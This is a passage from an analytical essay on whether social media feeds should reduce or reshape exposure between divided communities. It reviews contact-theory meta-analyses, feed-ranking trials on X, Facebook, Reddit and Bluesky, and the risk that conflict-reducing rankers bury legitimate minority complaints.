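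This means that reducing exposure in a feed may do less harm than contact theory suggests. Hiding a stranger's posts does little damage if they would have done little for a resident's view of the other community. The serious harm would come from hiding posts by people the resident knows or might get to know, such as colleagues, teammates or neighbours. A platform could protect existing friendships by always showing posts from mutual followers, whichever community they belong to. But that wouldn't help new friendships form, and these are most needed in a city where people have few friends in the other community.

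The experiments are also an imperfect guide because they add contact, whereas a feed that separates groups removes it. Someone who already knows ten members of the other community may learn little from meeting an eleventh but lose a great deal if all ten disappear from their feed.

Varshney's argument holds even if generalization fails completely. The shopkeeper who checks a rumour needs to trust one colleague, and doesn't need a high opinion of Muslims in general. Mousa similarly suggests that ties between football players might help their communities withstand a future crisis even if attitudes towards strangers stay the same. The Iraq experiment didn't test this. A test would have to follow whole towns through a period of tension, and it would matter which residents had the ties as well as how many.

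### What supporters of contact reply

Forbes objected that contact may improve relations between individuals but not between groups. Pettigrew and Tropp replied in a footnote that if lower prejudice generalizes broadly, the group level is necessarily involved. The reply is fair up to a point, but it depends on generalization, the theory's weakest point in later experiments. It also leaves out leaders and institutions, which can keep two groups in conflict after many of their members have stopped disliking each other.

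An experiment in Nigeria, where farmers and herders fight over land, tests Forbes's warning more directly because it assigned whole communities. Ten communities received an 18-month programme and five did not. Committees with members from both groups had $27,000 to spend on projects such as boreholes, and the programme also included public forums and mediation for local leaders. Afterwards, people in the ten communities reported better attitudes towards the other group and felt physically safer, and herders were more likely to visit the farmers' markets. Most residents hadn't taken part in the activities, so the researchers credit a change in what people thought their community accepted. These results run against Forbes's warning, but with only 15 communities and several activities at once, the experiment can't isolate the effect of contact.

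A newer meta-analysis is also more favourable than Lowe's. Clochard (2026), in *Reducing Prejudice*, combines 61 papers on in-person contact with more than 30,000 participants and finds an average effect of 0.29σ. Correcting for publication bias lowers it to 0.24σ. A deliberately cautious correction for selective analysis within studies gives 0.17σ, and the registered studies alone give 0.15σ. Effects on attitudes towards the whole group are a little smaller than effects on attitudes towards the people met, but still clearly positive. Only 8 of the 209 estimates are significantly negative. This is compatible with Lowe's forecast that a quarter of programmes would do harm, because a study of a slightly harmful programme would rarely find a statistically significant negative effect.

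The two reviews agree more closely than they appear to from their headline figures. Clochard includes programmes that combine contact with other activities. Lowe's average for such programmes is 0.13σ, close to the 0.15σ in Clochard's registered studies. Clochard also leaves out online contact and counts outcomes that researchers hadn't named in advance. It seems reasonable to expect a new programme to have an effect of 0.08σ to 0.15σ, or about 2 to 3 degrees in the imaginary city.

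Supporters can also argue that many experiments did not test contact under good enough conditions. Most papers claim to meet at least one of Allport's conditions, so Clochard paid online participants to rate how well each experiment met them, from 0 to 100. The averages were between 60 and 69, and no experiment scored above 90 on any condition. But if the conditions matter, experiments that come closer to meeting them should show larger effects, and neither Lowe nor Clochard found this consistently. In Clochard's data, experiments with stronger common goals had smaller effects, the opposite of what the cricket leagues showed. Clochard points out that nearly all the experiments had fairly strong common goals, so the data include little contact between real opponents.

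The argument about missing conditions cannot be tested if supporters look for the missing condition only after an experiment has failed. The cricket leagues provide more convincing evidence because Lowe varied whether players shared a common goal.

Lowe still thinks that policymakers should use contact where it is cheap, since its effects tend to be positive and it isn't clear that any other method would do better under equally strict review. One possible alternative is the kind of conversation tested in canvassing experiments in the United States. In Florida, canvassers asked residents to discuss transgender people and to try to see things from their point of view. These talks raised tolerance by 0.3σ to 0.4σ, and three later experiments found effects about half as large. Only some of the Florida canvassers were transgender, which let Lowe compare the effect of the conversation with the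 effect of meeting someone from the group. The conversation mattered more, since meeting a transgender canvasser added only about 0.1σ at the first follow-up and nothing clear after that.

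## The case for changing the kind of exposure, and what feed trials find

In the Florida canvassing experiment, the conversation mattered more than who the canvasser was. Similarly, some researchers who study recommender systems would have the operators of the imaginary city change which posts cross between the communities, and worry less about how many do.

Ovadya and Thorburn (2023), in *Bridging Systems*, call this aim bridging, meaning increasing mutual understanding and trust across divides. Part of their argument is that feeds direct attention to posts that provoke reactions, and because attention can bring money and power, people learn to write such posts. People who write politicians' online messages have reported that they need inflammatory language to compete. A feed that promoted posts both sides value would reward a different kind of politician.

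Understanding doesn't require agreement here. A resident might learn that the other community's values are closer to their own than they had assumed, and still keep all their political opinions. Ovadya and Thorburn also take up an idea from Jonathan Stray, who later led the largest trial described below, that the goal of a ranker should be to make conflict more constructive rather than to end it.

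They also hope to borrow methods from face-to-face programmes, and describe the effects of intergroup contact as "quite robustly positive". The preregistered contact experiments support that description only weakly, so the case for bridging needs evidence from feeds.

### Ranking by approval on both sides

Bridging-based ranking favours posts that people on both sides of a divide are likely to value. The system sorts users into two groups, using what they say about themselves or patterns in what they like. For each post, it estimates what share of each group would approve. It combines the two shares so that enthusiasm in one group can't make up for dislike in the other. The simplest way is to score each post by the lower share.

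Suppose the imaginary city has a northern and a southern community, and 100 readers from each have seen three posts (all numbers are invented):

| Post | Northern approvals | Southern approvals | Total | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a northerner mocks southerners | 90 | 5 | 95 | 5 |
| B: a southerner explains which roads will close for repairs | 42 | 38 | 80 | 38 |
| C: a southerner praises a southern politician | 10 | 75 | 85 | 10 |

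Ranking by total approval puts the posts in the order A, C, B. Ranking by the lower figure reverses that order, so the post about roads moves from last to first and the mockery moves from first to last.

A filter that only demotes hostile posts would move A to the end and leave the others as they were, which gives a third order (C, B, A). It wouldn't move the praise for the politician, which few northerners want to read, because that post isn't hostile. A system that hid the other community would remove B and C from a northerner's feed and leave A, the only one of the three posts that could make that reader think worse of southerners.

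Scoring by shares also stops a large community from outvoting a small one. If there were 900 northern readers and still 100 southern ones, with the same approval rates, post A would get 815 approvals, B 416 and C 165, but the bridging order would still be B, C, A. However, the rule gives each community something like a veto. A southerner's account of police violence that 80% of southerners and 8% of northerners approve of would rank below the road repairs, however accurate it was.

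Several systems already use some version of this rule. X's Community Notes, which attaches users' corrections to misleading posts, selects notes that people who usually disagree rate as helpful. Polis, an online consultation tool that Taiwan has used to inform digital policy, groups participants by how they vote and shows how much support each comment has in each group. Meta once used a similar signal to help rank comments.

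The rule doesn't depend on who wrote a post, so it could raise or lower exposure between the communities. In the example, it puts a southerner's post at the top of northern feeds. In a city where the most widely liked posts were all recipes from northern cooks, it would fill southern feeds with northern posts and show northerners hardly any southern ones. Researchers therefore have to measure whether a bridging ranker changes the amount of exposure.

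### Moving hostile posts up and down on X

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested the hostility filter in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024). *Science* published the study in 2025. They recruited 1,256 American X users, all Democrats or Republicans, in the summer before the 2024 presidential election. Each participant installed a browser extension that intercepted the X feed and reordered it before it appeared on the screen.

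A small model first picked out the political posts. A larger language model, GPT-3.5, then answered eight yes-or-no questions about each one, such as whether it expressed dislike of opposing partisans, support for political violence or opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post with at least four yes answers counted as hostile. These posts made up about a tenth of what participants saw before the experiment.

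The feeds were unchanged for the first three days. For the next seven, the extension moved hostile posts down the feed in one experiment and inserted extra ones in the other, each with its own control group. The day after it ended, participants who had seen fewer hostile posts rated the opposing party 2.1 degrees warmer on the feeling thermometer than their control group did (margin of error 0.15 to 4.06). Those who had seen more rated it 2.5 degrees colder than their control group did (0.17 to 4.79). The effects were similar for Democrats and Republicans.

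Both margins nearly reach zero, so either effect could be very small. But the two experiments used separate participants and moved feelings in the directions Piccardi and colleagues had predicted, so luck is a less likely explanation. Participants also probably weren't telling the researchers what they wanted to hear, since about three quarters said the extension hadn't affected their experience of X.

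In surveys inside the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts reported being 5 points less angry on a 100-point scale and nearly 4 points less sad. By the day after the experiment, Piccardi and colleagues no longer detected a difference in emotions.

Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that the team had removed nothing from anyone's feed because removal might raise concerns about censorship. In practice, moving hostile posts down the feed differed little from removing them. The extension multiplied a post's position by its hostility score and by 10, and moved it down that many places. A post in third place with a score of 5 dropped 3 × 5 × 10 = 150 places, and the average participant saw 158 posts a day. People in the reduced group saw 91% fewer hostile posts than their control group.

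An earlier laboratory version had produced a larger effect. In *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023) showed people a fixed feed and found that demoting antidemocratic posts reduced hostility towards the other party by about 0.25 standard deviations. The effect may be smaller in people's own feeds because those feeds are less controlled and people read many other things over ten days.

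### Did people see less of the other party?

Piccardi and colleagues don't report how many posts participants in the trial on X saw from supporters of the other party, so the results don't show whether that number changed. The trial is still often taken as evidence that the kind of exposure matters more than the amount.

Exposure to posts about the other party almost certainly did change. Suppose a Democrat's feed contains ten hostile posts, eight by Democrats attacking Republicans and two by Republicans attacking Democrats. Hiding all ten hides two posts by Republicans and eight about them. If most hostile posts in people's feeds came from their own side, the filter would have changed contact between the parties little and mainly reduced the attacks that each party's supporters read about the other.

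The experiment that added hostile posts fits this reading. The extension took the extra posts from the feeds of participants with the same political leaning, so Democrats who received them saw posts that X had already recommended to other Democrats, and then felt colder towards Republicans. This suggests that if an operator hides the other community's posts but leaves up attacks on it from residents' own side, the more harmful part of the feed remains. The inference is tentative because the researchers didn't record who wrote the posts.

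People who favour less exposure could also cite this result, since participants saw fewer posts about the other party and liked that party more. To separate the two explanations, a trial would have to show everyone the same number of posts by and about the other side and vary only which posts they saw.

### Five rankers on three platforms

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a longer trial with more kinds of ranking in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They built three entries from their research competition, chosen with help from a panel of academics, and added two rankers of their own. Those two use Perspective, software from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores comments for qualities such as compassion or insult. A browser extension changed volunteers' feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit between September 2024 and February 2025. Of the 9,386 people in the sample, 2,729 kept their ordinary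 feeds as a control group.

The five rankers differed a good deal:

- Uprank Bridging moved posts and comments up if they showed qualities such as curiosity, respect or reasoning.
- Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic did the same, and also moved down insults, threats, stereotyping and moral outrage.
- Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of the feed, mostly with posts that break political stereotypes, such as a conservative arguing for abortion rights.
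- Add News inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets of varied political leanings, up to 15% of the feed.
- Diverse Approval replaced posts about political and social issues with others that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value.

Stray and colleagues measured affective polarization with an index that combines feeling thermometers and questions about how comfortable people would be with friends from each party. Across all five rankers, the index fell by 0.027 standard deviations, which is like the median person moving past one of every 100 others.

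| Ranker | Affective polarization | Facebook, minutes a day | X, minutes a day | Reddit, minutes a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015σ | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042σ | −0.37 | +0.48 | −0.22 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020σ | −0.46 | +0.36 | −0.14 |
| Add News | −0.044σ | −0.38 | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011σ | +0.06 | −0.51 | +0.01 |

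Add News and the ranker that both promoted bridging posts and demoted toxic ones were the only two that individually had a statistically significant effect on polarization. The trial was too small to show whether these two worked better than the other three.

Part of the fall in the index came from the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party, which averaged about 40 degrees and shrank by about 1.5. This change is less certain than the fall in the index as a whole, because its margin of error just includes zero. People seem to have warmed to the other side and cooled towards their own by small and roughly equal amounts, although neither change was statistically significant on its own. Stray and colleagues compare the 1.5 degrees with the 2.1 that Piccardi and colleagues found, but Piccardi and colleagues asked only about the opposing party, so cooling towards one's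 own side couldn't have contributed to their result.

Participants also became a little more likely to say that most people can be trusted, by 1.7 points out of 100. This single question was the closest the trial came to measuring social cohesion.

Stray and colleagues found no significant effect on empathy for the other party, support for political violence, beliefs about the other party's support for violence, well-being or knowledge of the news. The margin of error allows for a reduction in support for political violence of at most about 0.015σ. Challenging Stereotypes was meant to correct exaggerated ideas of the other side. If anything, its users came to see the other side as 0.07σ more supportive of violence, though this could easily be chance.

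Three of the eight survey outcomes (polarization, trust and users' experience of the platforms) were statistically significant, so chance probably doesn't explain all three. But the polarization result is a single finding close to the significance threshold, and it needs to be replicated.

### What the most direct test of bridging found

Diverse Approval is the ranker closest to the three-post example, and Thorburn helped build it. GPT-4o-mini scored each post from 1 to 5 for how valuable, interesting and engaging an average Republican would find it, and again for an average Democrat. Posts that scored at least 3 for both could enter the feed, and their priority depended on the lower of the two scores. Of the five rankers, this one had the smallest estimated effect on polarization, and people spent half a minute a day less on X, about a sixth of their usual time there.

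That result is disappointing for bridging-based ranking, but it doesn't settle the question. The margin of error for polarization runs from a fall of about 0.05σ to a rise of about 0.02σ, a range that includes the results of the more successful rankers. The team also did not systematically check the language model's scores. The trial therefore tested posts that a model predicted both parties would like, while Community Notes uses people's actual ratings.

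The Perspective ranker that promoted constructive posts reduced polarization by an estimated 0.015σ, and the one that also demoted toxic posts reduced it by an estimated 0.042σ. The difference could be chance, but together with the trial on X it is weak evidence that much of the benefit comes from showing people fewer attacks. Add News doesn't fit that explanation, because it demoted nothing and had the largest estimated effect. It also didn't improve people's knowledge of the news, so it is unclear why it worked.

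None of this shows that the amount of exposure stayed the same. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* says that the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team has yet to analyse the text of the 196 million items participants saw, so the team has no count of posts from each side. The designs of two rankers suggest that exposure went up for some people. Challenging Stereotypes alternated between liberal and conservative posts, and Add News drew a quarter of its posts from left-wing outlets and a quarter from right-wing ones. Someone whose feed had leaned heavily one way would have seen more from the other side under either ranker.

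The team's rankers reduced polarization, although earlier trials on Facebook and Instagram had not. Some of those trials, covered in a later section, changed how much people saw from their own side. The team thinks the results differed because adding posts from the other side does little unless they are bridging posts. This may be right, but the ranker that selected most directly for bridging was the least effective.

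### Time on the platforms, and how people found them

Stray and colleagues' summary reports that people spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. These numbers may describe only the two Perspective rankers and not all five, because the supplementary results list the same numbers for those two alone, and a simple average of all five gives an increase of only 0.13 minutes on X.

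The results for single rankers are a better guide. On X, the ranker that demoted toxic posts and the one that challenged stereotypes clearly increased the time people spent, and Diverse Approval clearly reduced it. A less polarizing feed therefore doesn't have to lose users' time, which matters to companies. It might on some platforms, though, since four of the five rankers appeared to reduce time on Facebook. In Piccardi and colleagues' trial on X, people shown fewer hostile posts spent 42 minutes a day there, against 47 in the control group. They call the difference non-significant, but the trial can't rule out a loss of a tenth of users' time, which would matter to any platform.

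People also reported slightly worse experiences with the changed feeds, by 0.038σ on an index of questions such as whether they had learned something useful or had a meaningful connection with someone. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes accounted for most of the decline. Stray and colleagues suggest that news can be depressing, that surprising political posts can be unpleasant, and that posts from strangers may have pushed out posts that users valued. The ranker with the largest estimated reduction in polarization also had the largest estimated decline in experience. The ranker that demoted toxic posts reduced polarization almost as much without a significant decline in experience, so it is the most attractive of the five for an operator choosing today.

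### Turning down the loudest accounts on Bluesky

A ranker can also change whose posts people see within their own network. Engagement-based ranking tends to favour a few accounts that are good at provoking reactions, and readers may assume these accounts are typical. If 5 in every 100 residents write hostile posts, and the feed triples their share of what others see, a reader might conclude that 15 in every 100 are hostile.

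Brady, Doyle and colleagues (2026), in *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, studied this on Bluesky, which lets outsiders build feeds for its users. They submitted their plan to *Nature* for review before the study began, a format called a Registered Report that makes it harder to hide a null result. They randomly assigned 2,000 users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One listed posts chronologically, one imitated the engagement-based ranking of large platforms, and one gave less weight to politically extreme accounts.

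After the election, people with the engagement-based feed saw 57% more political posts than those with the chronological feed, according to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), an account from Brady's business school. They also overestimated how much people in their network disliked the other party. People with the new ranking saw less toxic and divisive material than those with the engagement-based feed, and they enjoyed Bluesky more.

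People's beliefs about what their own side thinks may matter in a divided city, as they seemed to in the Nigerian programme for farmers and herders. A resident who wrongly believes all their neighbours hate southerners may keep quiet about a southern friend.

However, a summary of the paper on Fabio Giglietto's website reports that the new ranking had no significant effect on animosity. The engagement-based feed had raised the dislike people perceived by about 4.5 points after the election, and giving extreme accounts less weight didn't clearly reverse this. This may be because the new ranking cut divisive content by only 6 or 7% compared with the engagement-based feed.

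It is also unclear what this ranking did. Brady told Kellogg Insight that the team made no decisions about content and only reduced the influence of extreme users, but the summary describes filters that also reduced toxicity and promoted constructive dialogue. Operators would have to define hostility if the ranking relied on a toxicity filter, but not if it only limited extreme users' influence.

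### Are the effects too small to matter?

A reduction of 0.027σ is about a third of the modest 0.08σ that Lowe found for contact. Stray and colleagues cite a review in which other methods of reducing polarization lowered the thermometer gap by an average of 5.4 degrees, more than three times their own result. Most of those methods were one-off exercises, such as a single conversation, and their effects tended to fade. A ranking change can run indefinitely and reach every user at almost no extra cost, so even a small effect could be worth having if it lasts, but six months is too short to show whether it would last for years.

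Researchers often translate such effects into years of rising polarization. Stanford University's *Social media research tool lowers the political temperature* (2025) equates the two degrees on X with about three years of change in American attitudes, and Stray and colleagues equate their 1.5 degrees with two and a half years. These conversions are correct, since the gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year, but they make the effects sound larger than they are. Someone who rated the parties 40 degrees apart would rate them 38.5 degrees apart, a change few of their acquaintances would notice.

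The trials probably underestimate what a platform could do. The extension worked only in a desktop browser, and most people use social media on their phones. About half of the participants in the six-month trial said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media, but the extension recorded an average of about 8.5 minutes a day across the three platforms. The new rankers therefore affected only a small part of what participants read on social media.

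Changing everyone's feed could also have further effects. People who feel less hostile may share fewer hostile posts, and politicians might change their tone if insults stopped bringing them attention. Stray and colleagues expect both to increase the benefit. Writers could also adapt in harmful ways, such as by putting the same scaremongering into polite language that a classifier scores as respectful. No trial has changed the feeds of a whole population, so the size and even the direction of these effects are guesses.

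The samples are also narrow. Researchers screened more than 250,000 people to find the 9,386, all Americans willing to let an extension record what they saw. About 17,000 installed it, and roughly half removed it within a week. The trial on X excluded people whose feeds had little politics. All three trials took place around the same presidential election and concerned political parties. Democrats and Republicans may dislike each other intensely, but most don't expect the other side to attack their homes. The results are therefore weak evidence about communities with a recent history of killing, where people might distrust even a road-repair notice because of who posted it.

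The companies that run platforms would also have to be willing to make the change. Some members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge are now building open-source feeds for Bluesky and related apps, which would at least let users of those apps choose them. According to the University of Copenhagen, Jason Burton and colleagues, who tested alternative rankers in a separate experiment, suggest that regulation may be needed where such rankers threaten a company's business.

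### Who decides what is hostile?

The definitions of hostility used in these trials are debatable. One of the eight questions that Piccardi and colleagues put to GPT-3.5 asked whether a post showed a biased evaluation of political facts. Under the instructions, such posts may "discuss a controversial issue with a certain political stance", which describes most political argument. However, taking a stance wasn't enough by itself to get a post demoted, because demotion required at least four yes answers.

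The Perspective ranker demoted moral outrage, which its makers define as anger at people who seem to violate the writer's ethical values. That covers a resident furious that police beat a neighbour as well as one furious about a rumour. The formula gave outrage a fairly small weight, and a post could offset it by giving reasons or telling a personal story, but a community with more to be angry about would still have its posts demoted more.

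Stray and colleagues report dropping a classifier for nuance because it mostly responded to the length of a comment. They also dropped classifiers for profanity, flirtation and sexually explicit language because these too often flagged constructive posts. The team caught these problems before or during a research project. An operator running a hundred classifiers in a dozen languages would probably miss some like them.

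The rankers that replaced posts changed the feed more than a filter does. Diverse Approval replaced all the posts it detected about political and social issues with its own selection. From mid-November, that selection also excluded state and city politics to focus on national issues. A user might therefore lose a friend's post about a local school and get one from a senator. In the imaginary city, this could remove the posts by colleagues and neighbours that the contact experiments suggest are most worth keeping. Reordering a feed is a milder change than replacing part of it, at least if users can still easily find the posts.

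### When a filter hides one community more than the other

Even a reasonable definition can have unequal effects if the software makes more mistakes about one group. Suppose northerners and southerners each write 1,000 posts, including 100 hostile ones. A filter catches 80 hostile posts from each group, but it also flags 5% of harmless northern posts and 15% of harmless southern ones, perhaps because it was trained on examples written mostly by northerners.

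northern posts flagged: 80 + 0.05 × 900 = 125

southern posts flagged: 80 + 0.15 × 900 = 215

The two communities are equally hostile, but the filter removes three times as many harmless posts from southerners. Northern readers would therefore see fewer southern posts, so a filter meant to change the kind of exposure would also reduce the amount. Anyone comparing the total number of posts removed from each community could easily conclude that southerners were more hostile.

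The trials give little evidence on whether this happened. In the trial on X, the classifier flagged 34% of the political posts in Republicans' feeds and 29% of those in Democrats' feeds. Republicans may have been shown more hostile posts, or the classifier may have misread more of the posts they saw; the figures don't show which. The figures are also grouped by the reader's party, which may differ from the writer's.

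The accuracy figures for the Perspective classifiers don't help either. For example, given one comment that stereotypes a group and one that doesn't, the stereotyping classifier scores the first higher 88% of the time. That average could hide much worse performance for one party, dialect or religion. The training comments came from sources such as Reddit, Wikipedia and *The New York Times*, which are a poor sample of how people talk in a divided city, particularly one with two languages.

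Before switching on such a filter, the city's operators could draw a random sample of posts from each community and ask readers from both to mark the hostile ones. They could then compare how often the filter flags posts from each community that readers consider harmless. Posts that northern and southern readers disagree about would be harder to handle, because the operators can't decide whose judgement to use by measuring accuracy.

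## The case against making low conflict the goal

Northern and southern readers will probably disagree most about posts that accuse someone of wrongdoing. A system scored on hostile replies can easily show these posts to fewer people, which improves its score just as settling the grievance between the two communities would.

Under separate feeds, people with a just complaint might never reach anyone who could help. This objection holds even if the separation makes every resident fonder of the other community.

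### Constructive and destructive conflict

The psychologist Morton Deutsch, who had co-written the early study of segregated and integrated public housing, set out the usual distinction between destructive and constructive conflict in a lecture. *Conflicts* (Deutsch, 1969) defines conflict as any case of activities getting in each other's way. The people involved may even want the same thing, like parents who disagree about which lotion to put on their son's mosquito bites. At the extremes, a conflict is destructive if everyone ends up dissatisfied and feels they have lost, and constructive if everyone is satisfied and feels they have gained.

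Destructive conflicts tend to spread to new people and new issues, and they can continue after everyone has forgotten the original cause. Each side tries to win, sees its own actions as more justified than the other's, and commits itself further to justify what it has already done. Both sides turn from persuasion to threats, and militants replace conciliatory leaders. Constructive conflicts are more like joint problem-solving, in which people share information honestly and accept that the other side has legitimate interests.

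*Ten Major Scientific Contributions* (Coleman, 2018) describes Deutsch's study of psychology classes in which some groups of students competed with each other for grades, while in other groups everyone received the group's average. Conflicts arose in both, but students in the competitive groups tended to treat them as fights to win, and those in the cooperative groups as problems to solve together. An observer who only checked whether the students disagreed would have missed this difference.

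Deutsch also distinguishes the manifest conflict, which is what people openly argue about, from the underlying one. Two brothers who fight over a television programme may really be fighting over their fair share of what the family has. If their parents remove the television, the evenings will be quieter but the brothers will still feel cheated. Deutsch calls superficial agreement reached before people have worked through the real issue "premature cooperation", and warns that it tends to be unstable.

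Conflict can also make powerful people notice a problem. If they are content with how things stand, they may ignore it until opposition from dissatisfied people makes the usual arrangements unworkable. Deutsch adds that they accept change more readily when it poses little threat to their standing or self-esteem. This is a reason to let complaints through, but it doesn't justify giving the angriest version of each complaint extra reach.

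Deutsch's definition works poorly when one side holds most of the power. Landlords who lose the right to turn away tenants of a certain religion may feel that they have lost, however fair the new law is. A platform that tried to leave every side satisfied would favour people who were already comfortable. It would also have to guess, because Deutsch judges a conflict by its outcome, and a ranking system has to place a post within seconds, before the outcome is known.

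### Adversaries, enemies and the causes of a quarrel

The political theorist Chantal Mouffe judges conflict by how opponents regard each other. Enemies want to destroy each other, while adversaries fight hard over ideas but accept each other's right to defend them. P2P Foundation's *Chantal Mouffe on Deliberative Democracy and Agonistic Pluralism* quotes her description of an adversary as "a legitimate opponent". Mouffe calls the relationship between adversaries agonism, and thinks democratic politics should turn enemies into adversaries without trying to end their disagreements.

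Suppose one southerner writes that the mayor's northern party is a disgrace and that voters should throw the whole useless lot out. Another writes calmly that northerners lack the maturity to vote and that the city should consider relieving them of the burden. Software that scores rudeness would probably penalize the first post more, even though it treats northerners as adversaries while the second treats them as enemies, or at least as people without equal rights.

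Electra's *Agonistic Democracy and Populism* describes the limits of Mouffe's theory. People who reject the shared rules of democracy can't take part in a contest between adversaries, so some enemies remain and someone has to decide who they are. Deutsch makes the related point that courts or negotiating rules let opponents push deeper into a dispute without violence only if they belong to a community strong enough to hold them to the rules. A city where militias were killing people last month may not have such a community, so the case for a short, announced restriction, rather than tolerating fierce argument, is strongest there.

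Jonathan Stray, Ravi Iyer and Helena Puig Larrauri apply these ideas to platforms. They warn that suppressing all conflict is "authoritarian pacification", but that supporting every side without limit lets the parties escalate unchecked. They don't want companies to judge which political movements are right, so they favour Stray's aim of making conflict more constructive. That is a better goal than suppressing conflict, although operators would still have to recognize which conflict is constructive, which is hard.

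Many professional peacebuilders use an approach called conflict transformation, in which they also ask whether anything has been done about the cause of a quarrel. John Paul Lederach began using the term in the late 1980s after working in Central America. In *Conflict Transformation*, he recalls that Latin American colleagues distrusted the older term, conflict resolution, and asked whether it was "just another way to cover up the changes that are really needed". His definition, in the book chapter *Defining Conflict Transformation*, includes both reducing violence and increasing justice, in people's dealings with each other and in social structures.

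Botes (2003), in *Conflict Transformation*, asked whether that term had brought anything new to the field, and found that people use it fairly interchangeably with "conflict resolution". The idea behind the newer term may matter more than the name, however, because ending a quarrel and dealing with its cause can require opposite actions from a ranking system.

### When a minority complains about the police

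Suppose that southerners are a fifth of the imaginary city's population and that the police stop and search them far more often than northerners (the numbers in this example are invented). In one month, southerners write 400 posts complaining about this. Many northerners trust the police, and some reply with insults, so each complaint draws an average of 12 hostile replies. The platform counts 20,000 hostile replies in total that month.

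The ranking model learns that posts mentioning searches or the name of a police station usually lead to hostile replies, so it starts ranking them lower, including new complaints that nobody has answered yet. Southerners keep writing these posts, but each one now reaches a tenth as many people and draws a tenth as many hostile replies.

before: 400 × 12 = 4,800 hostile replies to complaints

after: 400 × 1.2 = 480

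The city's total falls from 20,000 to 15,680, an improvement of about 22%. The police are stopping as many southerners as before.

Northerners benefit by seeing fewer posts that upset them, the operators can report progress, and police commanders face less public pressure. The complainants receive less abuse, which is a real benefit, particularly for someone who posted about a beating and woke up to a dozen insults. But nobody asked the complainants, and they might have preferred the abuse to losing their audience.

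The people who wrote the insults also benefit, because their replies trained the system to hide the complaints. They have silenced the complainants without persuading anyone. Lawyers call this a heckler's veto. If the hecklers realize this, they can do it on purpose by insulting anyone whose posts they want hidden.

Southerners lose the chance to change northerners' minds, and they may also stop noticing that they share a problem. Suppose 25 of the complaints concern the same officer. A southerner who used to see 30% of such posts would have seen seven or eight of them, enough to recognize a pattern. After the change, that share falls to 3%. If each post has the same independent chance of appearing, about 83% of southerners see at most one of the 25, and each person who complained may conclude that it was bad luck.

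Some northerners lose too. A few would have supported reform if they had known about the searches, and an honest mayor would have had a warning. If the anger eventually leads to a riot, the whole city suffers, after months that looked unusually calm. Kasara's study of Kenya suggests that this sequence is possible, because segregated localities had fewer everyday disputes but worse violence after the election, though the study didn't involve feeds or complaints about police.

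The operators could instead leave the complaints where they are and move the insulting replies down. That targets the people being hostile and makes the heckler's veto much harder to use. However, software may mistake a northerner's angry but accurate correction for an insult. Some complaints will also be false, and a false report that police have killed a child could get people hurt within hours, so the operators would need a way to check or briefly slow such reports. Neither problem requires them to hide a whole subject because readers are rude about it.

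Bridging-based ranking wouldn't protect the complaints either, because northerners could in effect veto them. Ovadya and Thorburn acknowledge the related danger that two sides may agree on something harmful. If northerners and southerners shared contempt for a small third community, posts expressing it could win approval from both.

### Contact may also reduce protest

Although this objection seems to favour more contact, which at least brings the complainant and the listener together, critics of contact theory have made a similar charge against the theory. They argue that friendly relations with a more powerful group may make members of a disadvantaged group less aware of injustice and less willing to fight it.

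*Meta-Analysis of the "Ironic" Effects of Intergroup Contact* (Reimer and Sengupta, 2022) combined 98 studies with 213,085 members of disadvantaged groups. The studies asked about contact with a more advantaged group and at least one of three outcomes: how much injustice people perceived, whether they took or planned collective action (such as joining a protest or signing a petition), and whether they supported policies to reduce inequality, such as affirmative action.

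| Outcome | Average correlation with contact | 95% range | Studies expected to find a positive link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived injustice | −0.07 | −0.10 to −0.04 | 31% |
| Collective action | −0.06 | −0.13 to 0.02 | 36% |
| Support for reparative policies | −0.07 | −0.14 to 0.00 | 25% |

On average, people with more contact perceived slightly less injustice and were slightly less inclined to act against it. A correlation of −0.07 is equivalent to about 0.14σ, a third of the 0.43σ that Pettigrew and Tropp found for contact and prejudice. The range for collective action includes zero. Results varied so much that Reimer and Sengupta would expect a quarter to a third of studies, or slightly more, to find that more contact goes with more support for change. Contact can make a disadvantage easier to see, for instance when a southerner learns that no northern colleague has ever been searched.

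The correlation between contact and perceived injustice was stronger (−0.13) in studies that asked adults directly about pleasant contact, such as time spent with friends from the advantaged group. The critics had this kind of contact in mind, so these studies support their argument more than the overall average does.

However, Reimer and Sengupta are cautious about what causes the link. Of the 140 samples in their analysis, 126 came from surveys that questioned people only once. Activists may avoid friendships with members of the advantaged group, in which case protest reduces contact. Or wealthier members of a minority may meet more people from the majority and suffer less discrimination.

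Negative contact may also explain much of the link. People who had more positive contact tended to have less negative contact, and negative contact went with perceiving more injustice and taking more collective action. Once Reimer and Sengupta controlled for negative contact, positive contact no longer had a clear relation to any of the outcomes. So people who get along well with the majority may protest less because the majority has treated them better, rather than because friendship keeps them from noticing injustice. Their lower ratings of injustice could be accurate for them, even if their community as a whole still faces it.

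The risk remains for planned programmes, because they try to produce pleasant contact. The effect may depend on what people talk about. Reimer and Sengupta cite studies in which positive contact increased disadvantaged people's willingness to act when members of the advantaged group acknowledged the injustice or supported change. In the imaginary city, a northerner who befriends a southerner might encourage a protest by saying that the searches are wrong, or discourage one by changing the subject.

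Contact also affects people other than the disadvantaged. *Friendship Diversity and Adolescents’ Civic Action and Commitment to Social Change* describes earlier findings that friendships with members of disadvantaged groups can increase majority members' support for change. *Fostering Solidarity Among Ethnic Minority Groups* found that minority members who had positive contact with other minorities were more willing to act in solidarity with them. If the city had a third community that the police also searched often, a system that separated it from the southerners might reduce quarrels between the two but also make a joint campaign less likely.

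### Who may choose the goal?

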